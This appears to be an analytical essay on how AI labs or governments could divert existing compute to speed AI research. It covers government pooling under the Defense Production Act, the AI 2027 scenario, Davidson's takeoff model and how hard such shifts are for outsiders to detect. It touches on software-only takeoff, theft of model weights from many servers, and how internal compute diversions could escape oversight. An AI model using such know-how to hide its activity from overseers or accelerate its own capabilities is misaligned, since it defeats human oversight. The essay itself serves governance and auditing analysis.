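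Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company allocates compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Dean expects the leading developer to have 300,000 copies in early 2027, so Anthropic would need a tenfold increase in roughly half a year to match his forecast. The comparison is loose because an agent waiting for an experiment to finish uses far less compute than a copy that constantly generates text.

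In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety research about 6% of its research and development compute, and 12% of the compute used for research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures are conservative, because if work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Dean expected safety to get 3% of a leading developer's internal research workloads in 2026, excluding training runs.

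Labor was scarcer in 2026 than Dean expects it to be in 2027. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention. At Anthropic, human review of code had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A developer that still needs this much human help would gain less from moving many of its chips to experiments than one whose AI researchers could work alone.

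It is also hard to tell how much of the recent acceleration came from AI and how much from chips. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, which then accounts for part of the progress. In his formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling compute alone makes progress 37% faster, and doubling labor alone makes it 46% faster.

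With labor held constant, the 22-fold increase in experiment compute in Dean's forecast would make progress four times as fast. Diverting existing compute to experiments would by itself make progress 2.2 times as fast, and building more compute would by itself make it 1.8 times as fast. If experiments started with 15% of compute instead of 6%, the factor from diversion would be only about 1.5. These estimates leave out what the developer would lose by giving training runs a smaller share of compute.

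## How much a government could gain by pooling companies' compute

A government could combine the fleets of several rival developers, whereas a single developer can only rearrange its own fleet or rent from others. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers had about 6.1 million H100e in total, of which OpenAI, the largest, had 1.74 million. A project with all five fleets would have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, as large an increase as 11 months of growth at fourfold a year. The total counts no chip twice, because Epoch AI excludes from each developer's total any chips its parent company rents to others. For example, the chips that Google rents to Anthropic count only as Anthropic's.

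| Compute in the pool, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Gain factor k over OpenAI's fleet | Time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest developers | 6.1 | 3.5 | 11 months |
| All operating AI chips in the United States | 11.5 | 6.6 | 16 months |
| All operating AI chips in the world | 16 | 9.2 | 19 months |

No government controls all of the world's compute. The United States comes closest, and its row in the table is based on the assumption that it hosts 72% of the 16 million H100e. That share is consistent with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. If only 12 million H100e were operating, the world figure would fall to 17 months.

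The gains from pooling compute and from ending service to customers would multiply. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, or 0.87 million H100e. If a government devoted all five fleets entirely to research, the project would have seven times as much research compute as OpenAI had, a gain equivalent to 17 months.

The possible gain shrinks as the leading company's share of the world's compute grows. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. If OpenAI's share rose that way from 11% to 22%, pooling every chip in the world would multiply its compute by only 4.6, equal to 13 months of growth if its compute quadruples every year.

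### The "Manhattan Project" estimate

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its top recommendation to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in "IV. The Project" in *Situational Awareness* that scientists will gradually agree that AGI is close and that the government will then step in, as it did with the atomic bomb.

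In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run they knew of. They assumed that the government would consolidate private compute and that total investment would match the Apollo program's peak of 0.8% of US output, or about $244 billion a year.

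In one calculation, Berg and Ho give the project 27 million H100e, which would need 7.4 GW of power. At 40% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, that many chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They think the government could find the power, because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

Most of those chips did not exist yet. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and expected about $230 billion a year in new spending. Over the two and a half years to the end of 2027, that comes to $575 billion, so existing hardware makes up about 15% of the combined value. Its share of the compute is even smaller, because they expected each dollar to buy 30% more compute every year. At most about 4 million of the 27 million H100e were therefore available to divert.

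Berg and Ho also estimated that consolidation alone would make the largest run four to five times as large, if the project used the same fraction of its compute for that run as companies do. They equate this to about a year of progress, which is close to the 11 months calculated from Epoch's later figures. The remaining factor of at least 100 in the 500-fold increase would come from new chips and from using the whole stock for one run.

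Private companies have since overtaken much of this plan. Judging by Epoch's count of chip sales, they had installed or ordered about 14 million H100e for the United States by the end of 2025, and the total has probably passed 27 million in 2026. Part of the difference arises because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's output, which is far more than Apollo cost at its peak. Public money would now add relatively little to the construction companies are already paying for, so a national project could now contribute mainly by pooling compute.

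Berg and Ho acknowledge that a government might start such a project during a war over Taiwan, when new chips would be hardest to get. They also warn that the trial runs before a huge run would delay even a government that pooled its companies' compute immediately.

### National pooling in AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), both China and the United States consider pooling companies' compute. China begins to nationalize its AI research around DeepCent, a fictional company, in mid-2026. A group of developers led by DeepCent soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute. The government sends more than 80% of new chips to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and by February 2027 the zone holds 40% of China's compute. By August DeepCent uses nearly all of the country's compute, except for chips at sites too poorly secured against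 American cyberattacks.

Raising DeepCent's share of the country's compute from half to nearly all gives a k of almost 2, equivalent to six months of growth at fourfold per year. The gain over the whole scenario is larger but less clear. In Dean's compute forecast, China devotes 90% of its AI compute to developing AGI by the end of 2027, but the forecast gives the starting share as 20% in one place and 40% in another. Concentration alone therefore gives a k of 4.5 or 2.25, equivalent to 13 or 7 months.

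Even so, China stays behind, with 10% of the world's AI compute in August 2027. OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent's research moves half as fast as OpenBrain's, mainly because it has less compute.

The American plan is only a contingency at that point, two months before the story splits into its two endings. If the country's lead were in danger, the White House would use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute would rise from 20% to 50%. This is a k of 2.5, equivalent to eight months. Pooling the compute of the five real developers in 2025 gives a larger gain, 11 months, because OpenBrain starts with a larger share of the total.

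### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a Korean War-era law that gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains its two main powers of compulsion:

- **Priority orders.** The president can require a company to fulfill a defense contract before its other work. The government uses this power routinely, including for software and computing services.
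- **Allocation.** The president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way he considers necessary for national defense. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War, but has barely used it since.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic dropped its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Writing about the dispute, Rozenshtein argues that the government's case is strongest when it asks for something the company already sells and weakest when it asks for a new product. The DPA regulations generally let a company refuse a priority order for a service it doesn't perform. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

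On that reasoning, the law plausibly covers cloud capacity. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave all rent out AI chips, so a government ordering chip time would be buying a service they already sell. The government could displace OpenAI and Anthropic by placing priority orders with these suppliers. It would have to pay for the compute, and at $2 per H100e-hour, renting as much as the other four developers had at the end of 2025 would cost about $76 billion a year.

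Chips that a company keeps for its own research or advertising are harder for the government to redirect. The company could object that it doesn't offer them to anyone, so the government would probably have to rely on its allocation authority. The word "facilities" seems to cover a data center, and Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. But nobody has tested whether the government could use this authority to give a competitor access to a company's research chips.

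The DPA no longer lets the government requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Berg and Ho are therefore mistaken in writing that the government could use the Act to requisition power plants. To carry out the plan in AI 2027, the government would have to leave the data centers with their owners and redirect only their use, or rely on a new law.

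The Act has been on short extensions. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and its main powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap spending law signed in early September extended programs that include defense production. Authority under that law runs until 11 December at the latest, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

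The proposed Modernization Act would renew the DPA for five years but add conditions on priority orders and allocation. Under the bill, the president could not control the general distribution of "any material" in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. The DPA lists materials and services separately, so this limit may not apply to rented chips.

Companies would probably challenge a DPA order in court. Defying an order risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which can happen within days. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped Hegseth's threat by the end of the week and moved instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic vowed to challenge in court. But a threat can work without an order if companies would rather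 negotiate than go to court.

Pooling by agreement would avoid some of these disputes. The DPA also allows voluntary agreements that let competitors cooperate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust law. The Trump administration set up such agreements for munitions makers in 2026, after nine months of preparation, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. An agreement among AI developers might take just as long to prepare, and the developers would have to agree on who leads the project.

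The government could also try to gain influence as a shareholder. Senior officials have reportedly discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, and Sam Altman has floated the idea of OpenAI giving the government shares, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A minority stake would not by itself let the government reallocate a company's chips.

### China's smaller pool

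China's government may find it easier to give such orders, but it has much less compute to pool. If China has 10% of the world's operating AI compute, its total at the end of 2025 was about 1.6 million H100e. Even if the government had pooled every AI chip in the country perfectly, it would have had slightly less compute than OpenAI alone. Dean's estimate of 12 to 13% would make the total about 2 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI had.

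China has built a network that could help connect scattered sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that the Future Network Test Facility began operating on 3 December 2025. It links 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is a data-center services company, and its figure means little unless we know what the computers were doing. The figure is believable for jobs that rarely communicate, such as Covenant-72B's training over the internet. For synchronous training, the roughly 10 milliseconds a signal takes to travel 1,243 miles through fiber would be a long delay.

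Chips in underused data centers would be the easiest to pool, because no customer would lose service. If a fifth of China's chips were idle, putting them to work would increase the compute in use by 25%, and if half were idle, it would double the compute in use. Idle chips would make it less disruptive for China to pool the full 1.6 million H100e, but they would not add to that total, because Epoch counts the chips companies have bought, whether or not they are in use.

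Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, so China would need about 14 such sites to match Colossus 2. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly half what OpenAI got at the end of 2025, so a pool built on Huawei's chips would need about twice the electricity for the same compute.

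Poor software further reduces the value of those chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as poorly documented, unstable and buggy. Chinese developers therefore prefer Western chips when they can get them. They can train on domestic chips at extra cost, but a national project would have to combine both kinds.

### Making five fleets work as one

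An American project would have a similar problem, because the five fleets mix chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. If the government put OpenAI in charge and OpenAI could use only Nvidia hardware, it would gain SpaceXAI's 0.62 million H100e, about 0.8 million from Meta's Nvidia chips, and whatever Nvidia chips Anthropic had. Without Anthropic's, the pool would hold 3.2 million H100e, which gives a k of 1.8 and would be worth five months instead of 11. Engineers could adapt OpenAI's software to the other chips, but that would use up some of the time the project was meant to save. Anthropic could use nearly the whole pool from the start because its software already runs on three of the four kinds of chip. The choice of lead developer could therefore matter more than a few hundred thousand extra chips.

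The sites are also far apart. Dean points out that even OpenAI rented from at least three cloud companies in 2024 and probably couldn't connect those companies' data centers well enough for a training run larger than its main cluster allowed. Under a legal order to pool, the largest practical run would therefore depend on the size of the biggest single site, not on the pooled total of 6.1 million H100e. If Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, less than a fifth of the five developers' combined total a year earlier.

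Security could force the project to leave some sites out, as it does for China in AI 2027. Using a rival's data center to run a secret model means copying the model there and trusting that site's staff and network. In the scenario, thieves take about 4% of a model from each of 25 servers that hold copies of it, in pieces small enough to avoid an obvious surge in traffic, and finish in under two hours. Spreading a model across five companies' data centers would give thieves many more places to try.

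The public would also notice if the project took the chips that serve customers. Many of ChatGPT's users are in allied countries. An American decision would take away tools that governments and companies there depend on, and they might turn to Chinese models. A government could avoid much of this by pooling only research compute. If the other developers also use about half of their chips for research, k would still be 3.5, because the leader's research compute and the pool's would both be half as large.

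### Many jobs instead of one

Most of the technical obstacles apply to a single very large training run, and a national project would not have to start with one. The experiments that take up most of a developer's research budget are separate jobs, which can run at different sites and on different chips. DeepMind's researchers could keep using TPUs in one state while OpenAI's used Nvidia chips in another. They would need to share their results, but that takes far less bandwidth than splitting a training run between sites.

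Single sites can already handle large experiments. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of these runs at once. A pool six times that size could therefore test hundreds of ideas at GPT-4's scale without connecting its sites.

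This reply answers the objections about links and largely answers those about incompatible chips. But it also makes the gain from pooling less impressive, because the five developers already run separate experiments on these chips. If the government pools only research compute, the project has 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, but the country has no more than before. The country gains only if the project chooses better experiments than the five competing developers would.

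A government might gain by pooling companies' compute. The companies keep their results secret, so they presumably repeat many of one another's experiments, and a shared project could use that compute for something new. In AI 2027, China's developers pool their findings and data as well as their chips. But five independent teams may try a wider range of ideas than one project under a single leader, and competition gives them a reason to hurry.

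The gain for the leading developer also depends on whether it receives the other companies' researchers. Under Tadepalli's formula, multiplying compute by 3.5 with the same staff makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Multiplying both compute and staff by 3.5 makes research 3.5 times as fast, provided the larger group works as efficiently as the smaller one. A government can order chips to be redirected, but researchers who object to the project can quit.

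## How much construction time each diversion replaces

If compute grows fourfold a year, the construction time each diversion replaces ranges from about an hour for the largest training run over the internet to 15 months for the shift to experiments in AI 2027's compute forecast. The diversions also vary widely in speed, cost and how easily outsiders would notice them.

| Diversion | Gain factor k | Time equivalent | Time to carry out | Main obstacle | Reversible? | Visible to outsiders? |
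|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves its serving chips to research | 2 | 6 months | Weeks | Lost customers and revenue | Chips yes, customers perhaps not | Yes, if a service stops |
| OpenAI puts all its research chips into one run | 1.5–4 | 3.5–12 months | Days to weeks | Lost experiments | Yes | Hardly |
| Anthropic rents Colossus 1 | 1.16–1.25 | 5 weeks to 2 months | Weeks | Few such sites, high price | Yes, on 90 days' notice | Yes |
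| DeepMind takes all of Google's running chips | 2.2 | 7 months | Months, or years if contracts must end first | Cloud contracts | Yes | Partly |
| Meta's laboratory takes all of Meta's running chips | 1.8 | 5 months | Weeks to months | Advertising revenue | Yes | Only through weaker advertising |
| OpenAI adds Ethereum's old mining cards | 1.5 on paper | Under 4 months on paper | Months | Little memory, slow links | Yes, by resale | Yes, in card prices |
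| A developer refits a Bitcoin mine | 1 | None | About a year | Still needs new chips | Hardly | Yes |
| Volunteers train over the internet | 1.0002 | An hour | Days to weeks | Slow connections | Yes | Yes |
| AI 2027's developer shifts compute to experiments | 1.2–5.8 | 6 weeks to 15 months | About a year | Needs AI that can do research | Yes | Hardly |
| A government pools five developers' fleets | 3.5 | 11 months | Months | Law, mixed chips, distant sites | With difficulty | Yes |

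Most of the times given for carrying out a diversion are judgments about how long managers, engineers and lawyers would need. The main exception is the Colossus 1 lease, whose time is based on when Anthropic expected to have the whole site, which was within a month.

The time equivalents understate how much construction a diversion can replace. To double its research compute with new hardware at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed another 0.87 million H100e and a site of about 1 GW, and such a site takes one to three and a half years to build. The four fleets that a government would add to OpenAI's contain 4.4 million H100e, enough to fill nearly five such sites. Builders could work on all five at once, though they would compete for the same chips, turbines and transformers.

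A slow transfer loses part of its value because the recipient's own fleet keeps growing. If a developer's fleet grows fourfold a year, a batch of chips that would double it today would increase it by only 50% in six months. The batch would then replace three and a half months of growth instead of six. Pooling loses less value to delay because the rivals' fleets grow too.

### Which gains multiply

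The compute that a developer has for experiments is a product of four numbers:

experiment compute = world's stock × developer's share × research share × experiments' share of research

A diversion raises one or more of the shares. If two diversions raise different shares, their gain factors multiply. For example, pooling the five fleets raises the leader's share of the world's stock from 11% to 38%, a factor of 3.5, and ending service to customers raises the research share from half to all, a factor of 2. Together they give seven times OpenAI's research compute. The time equivalents add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Pooling is equivalent to 11 months and ending service to 6, so the two together are equivalent to 17 months.

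The formula also sets an upper limit on how much growth a diversion can replace, because no share can exceed 100%. A project that used every operating AI chip in the world for research, which nobody could do, would have 18 times OpenAI's research compute, equivalent to 25 months of growth.

Separate batches of chips add rather than multiply. Suppose the project also took the 0.7 million H100e that Google uses internally outside DeepMind and the 0.8 million that run Meta's recommenders. The pool would grow from 6.1 to 7.6 million H100e, raising k from 3.5 to 4.4 and the time equivalent from 11 to 13 months. Multiplying 3.5 by Google's 2.2 and Meta's 1.8 would wrongly give a k of 14, which implies a pool of 24 million H100e, 1.5 times what the whole world was running.

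Some of the cases also involve the same chips. Colossus 1 is already in the pool as part of SpaceXAI's fleet, so leasing it to Anthropic, another member, adds nothing to the pool. The chips Google rents to Anthropic are also in the pool, so taking over Google's cloud capacity would not add them again.

The AI 2027 forecast has a less obvious overlap. Experiments rise from 6% to 35% of compute, a k of 5.8, partly because customers' share falls. Multiplying that k by 2 for ending service to customers would count some of the diversion twice and give experiments 70% of compute. Customers have only 13% left by late 2027, and moving all of it to experiments would raise the experiments' share to 48%, a k of 8.

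### The same gain when growth is slower

If growth falls below fourfold a year, the same chips are worth more months.

| Diversion | k | Fourfold growth | Threefold | 2.5-fold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting Colossus 1 | 1.25 | 2 months | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Serving chips to research | 2 | 6 months | 8 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Pooling five developers | 3.5 | 11 months | 14 months | 16 months | 22 months |
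| Compute to experiments (AI 2027) | 5.8 | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months | 30 months |
| Pooling plus ending service | 7 | 17 months | 21 months | 25 months | 34 months |

If compute doubles each year, the sevenfold gain replaces 2.8 years of construction. The project has no more chips in that column than in the others, but a rival relying on construction would need longer to match it.

The growth rate affects these results more than errors in the compute estimates do. If OpenAI's fleet was at either end of Epoch's 90% range and the other four were at their medians, pooling plus ending service would give a k between 6 and 9. At fourfold annual growth, that would replace 15 to 19 months of construction, a much narrower range than the table's.

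The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and that rate has since slowed to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leaders are buying compute faster than that. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so at that rate their compute would grow roughly 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year. But the rise in rental prices in early 2026 could have canceled a year of that improvement. Fourfold growth still looks reasonable for the leaders in 2026, but too high for the industry as a whole.

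### Davidson's model of a rising share

A diversion temporarily speeds up the growth of a developer's research compute but doesn't change the long-run rate. Suppose a developer's total compute grows fourfold a year and the share used for research rises from half to all. If the shift takes one year, research compute grows eightfold that year and fourfold the next. If it is spread evenly over two years, research compute grows about 5.7-fold in each. Extrapolating either the eightfold or the 5.7-fold rate to the third year would overestimate research compute, because growth would have returned to fourfold.

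Tom Davidson built this limit into a model of AI takeoff that he wrote in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was possible. He then divided the growth of the largest training run into its sources:

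effective compute in the run = quality of algorithms × compute per dollar × spending on the run

spending on the run = world spending on chips × the run's share of those chips

The growth rates of the four sources add up. Davidson estimated how each would grow once investors recognized AI's economic potential:

| Source | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Quality of algorithms | 2.2 years |
| Compute per dollar | About 3 years at first, then faster |
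| World spending on chips | About 3 years |
| The run's share of the world's AI chips | About 1 year, until it reaches a limit |

The share is the fastest source and the only one that soon stops. While it rises, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year. Once the share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 2.5-fold. (Davidson also describes the share as growing threefold a year. That conflicts with his stated growth rate of 72%, which amounts to a doubling, and only a doubling fits the fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold.)

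Diversion saves a larger fraction of the time when the gap is smaller. Suppose the share can rise tenfold before it reaches its limit, and the other sources grow 2.5-fold a year. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take ten years without any rise in the share. With the rise, the other sources need to supply only a factor of 1,000, which takes seven or eight years. For a 100-fold gap, the rise cuts the time from five years to between two and three. The saving is about two and a half years in both cases.

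These simple estimates leave out AI's contribution to research, which shortens Davidson's best-guess takeoff from about 12 years to five in his full model. That model also moves compute directly into AI research, since he assumes that AI systems working on software would quickly come to use as much as about 20% of the world's compute.

In his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says that using a larger fraction of the world's chips "plays a central role" in takeoffs shorter than a year. He warns that recent progress from this source "can only go on for so long". In 2023 he thought the largest training run's share of the world's chips could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and he expected the remaining room to shrink to 10- to 100-fold by 2030. If powerful AI turned out to be easy to build, it would arrive while that share was still small,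 leaving a developer more chips to divert.

That room seems to have shrunk early. GPT-6 Astra probably trained on the equivalent of 200,000 to 300,000 H100s, which is 1 to 2% of the stock operating at the end of 2025. That share could in theory rise 50- to 100-fold, but synchronous training favors a single site, and the largest one, Colossus 2, has only four to six times the compute Astra's run used. Davidson's limit may therefore be much closer for one large run than for research split into many separate jobs.

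The reserve can also grow. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unused investment as a fixed pool that developers gradually consume. A commenter objected that the pool doubles every couple of years as chip production grows, because its size depends on the fraction of chips that the largest run uses. The objection is right if spending on that run stays constant. For a developer that is growing quickly, the factor it could gain by diverting compute rises only if everyone else's compute grows faster than its own, and the leading developers' compute is currently growing faster than everyone else's.

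### The leaders are absorbing the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, with fourfold growth for the two companies and threefold for the world, a joint share of 20% would reach about 80% within five years. The time for a share to rise from s to S is

ln(S / s) ÷ ln(leaders' growth ÷ world's growth),

so the result depends on the ratio of the two growth rates. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold, as it recently did, the two companies reach 80% in a little over three years.

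Epoch notes that the remaining compute would run out sooner if more than two developers were growing this fast. The five largest developers had 38 to 51% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would be using all of it by some time between early 2028 and mid-2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, because some chips are in China, some run other companies' products, and many are under long contracts that a developer would have to buy out.

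The money for this seems to be available. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which examines Anthropic's plans, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier compute. Chips are harder to get than money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and found that the industry was still buying too little compute to meet demand. Developers with fast-growing revenue can outbid other users for this limited supply.

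Once the leaders have absorbed most of the existing chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories produce new ones. Epoch calculates that quadrupling compute each year would require investment to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, investment would have to roughly triple annually, and after two years it would exceed $9 trillion, more than a quarter of what the American economy now produces. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not predict a sudden stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

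The forecast could still be too early. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's amount. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI also expects its growth to slow slightly. It forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and if that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. With better chips, its compute would grow faster than that.

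The larger a developer's share of the world's compute, the less it could gain by taking the rest. If one developer held half, taking the other half would give it a k of only 2. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would replace nine months of construction, compared with 19 months for OpenAI at the end of 2025 with fourfold growth. But the developer's serving fleet would have grown along with the rest of its compute. If it still used half of its chips to serve customers, it could double its research compute by ending service to them. Leading companies would increasingly hold the divertible chips themselves, and each company's management could reassign its chips without a contract, a purchase or a court order.

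### Whether one jump is enough

People who see little danger in diversion can point out that it only postpones the wait for new hardware. Once a developer has moved its serving chips to research, rented what it could and taken the chips from its parent company's other businesses, lead times limit its growth again. It might even grow more slowly than before, because it has given up revenue that would have paid for chips. If diversion doubles its research compute but reduces yearly growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold, then after about 18 months it has no more research compute than it would have had without the diversion, and from then on it has less.

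This argument assumes that progress cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, that nothing the developer builds during the burst does lasting harm, and that outsiders would use the later delay. A government that notices the danger only after the jump may still face the new capability for a year or more, even if further progress is slow.

The case for alarm is that a single jump in compute might start a software-only takeoff, in which AI progress could continue without new construction. A developer just short of building AI that can replace its researchers might get there with a burst of extra compute.

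Whether it would continue depends on how much research each improvement takes. Davidson roughly estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.25 doublings in the quality of algorithms. Each doubling of quality then takes 1.74 times as much research as the last, since 2^(1/1.25) = 1.74. If AI does all the research, and a doubling of quality lets the same chips do twice as much of it, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before (1.74 ÷ 2), so progress accelerates. If research also needs experiments, and compute and labor have equal weights with an elasticity of 1, a doubling of quality raises research effort only 1.41-fold on the same chips. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last, so progress slows.

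A diversion adds research effort once, which shortens every doubling by the same proportion, so it does not change whether successive doublings get shorter or longer. Research that was slowing down starts faster but keeps slowing down. In the alarming case, compute matters enough that the developer cannot automate research without the extra chips, but little enough that research keeps accelerating once those chips are in use. If compute hardly matters, the takeoff happens even without a diversion, and if it matters a great deal, the takeoff stalls once the diverted chips are all in use.

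Reallocating compute can start a takeoff immediately only if the threshold is also near. Davidson wrote in 2023 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about once a year. A developer whose compute also grows fourfold a year increases its effective compute eightfold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold jump in compute would bring a threshold in effective compute forward by 11 months, instead of the 17 months it would save if only compute were growing. A threshold three years away would still be about two years away after the jump. If the threshold was less than 11 months away, the takeoff could begin as soon as the developer had put the new chips to use.

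Davidson gave about a 65% chance of a temporary software-only takeoff once AI could do everything that human professionals can. He expected the first doubling of software quality after that to take a month or less, unless expensive experiments or months-long training runs slowed it down. At that speed, the years it takes to build a data center would give outsiders no useful warning. But his estimate of the returns to research depends partly on a figure he called shaky, the growth of spending on software research. Later attempts to measure how well labor can replace compute have also produced conflicting results. In 2026, AI agents at the leading companies still needed frequent human help, so AI could not yet do everything that human professionals can.

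### What outsiders can see

Outsiders are most likely to notice a diversion that involves a second company or the public. Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 lease on the day it raised its customers' limits, and SpaceX had to disclose the price to investors. OpenAI had to tell users it was closing Sora. If a government seized control of several fleets, the companies would probably go to court within days.

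Even these signs can mislead. A rise in chip rental prices shows that someone wants more compute, but not who or why. Tighter usage limits or a pause in sign-ups could mean that a developer has moved chips to research, or just that it has too many customers. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed a popular release. Such restrictions are common during a general shortage, so another would attract little suspicion.

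Public records of data centers track buildings better than use. Epoch AI's survey covers 86 sites and only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A separate Epoch AI list of record-breaking sites gives each site's owner and user. Its September 2024 entry for Colossus 1 names Anthropic as the user, although xAI was still using the site then and the lease was 20 months away. The entry shows the current user but not when the user changed.

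A developer that changes how it uses its own chips leaves even less evidence. If OpenAI moved chips from customers to researchers, its buildings, power capacity and rental bill would stay the same, and satellite images would not show the change. A developer that gave only its new chips to research would not even have to take a service away from anyone.

A large transfer could also go unnoticed because existing estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's upper bound for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is about 60% above its median estimate. Google could have given DeepMind enough extra chips to cover that difference, which is equal to four months of growth, without taking DeepMind's total outside the published range. OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have disclosed its power capacity over several years, and a change in how it uses that power would not show up in the figure.

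To expose an internal diversion, a developer would have to publish its total compute and the shares that go to customers, training runs, experiments and AI researchers. It would also have to report large transfers soon after making them, because it could make most of a major shift between two annual reports. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. An activity that started with 1% of a fleet and kept growing at that rate would need 64% of it after six months, though use of the agents cannot grow that fast for long.

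Outside auditors could check the totals against cloud bills and the shares against records from the software that assigns jobs to chips. Developers appear to keep the necessary records already. OpenAI reported how its reinforcement learning chips moved within a single week in August 2026, and Anthropic published the share of compute that safety research used in a sample week in July. Companies would also need common definitions. Dean's and Epoch's figures for experiments in 2024 are far apart, largely because Dean and Epoch define the categories differently. Without common definitions, a developer could report a steady split while its chips moved to very different work.
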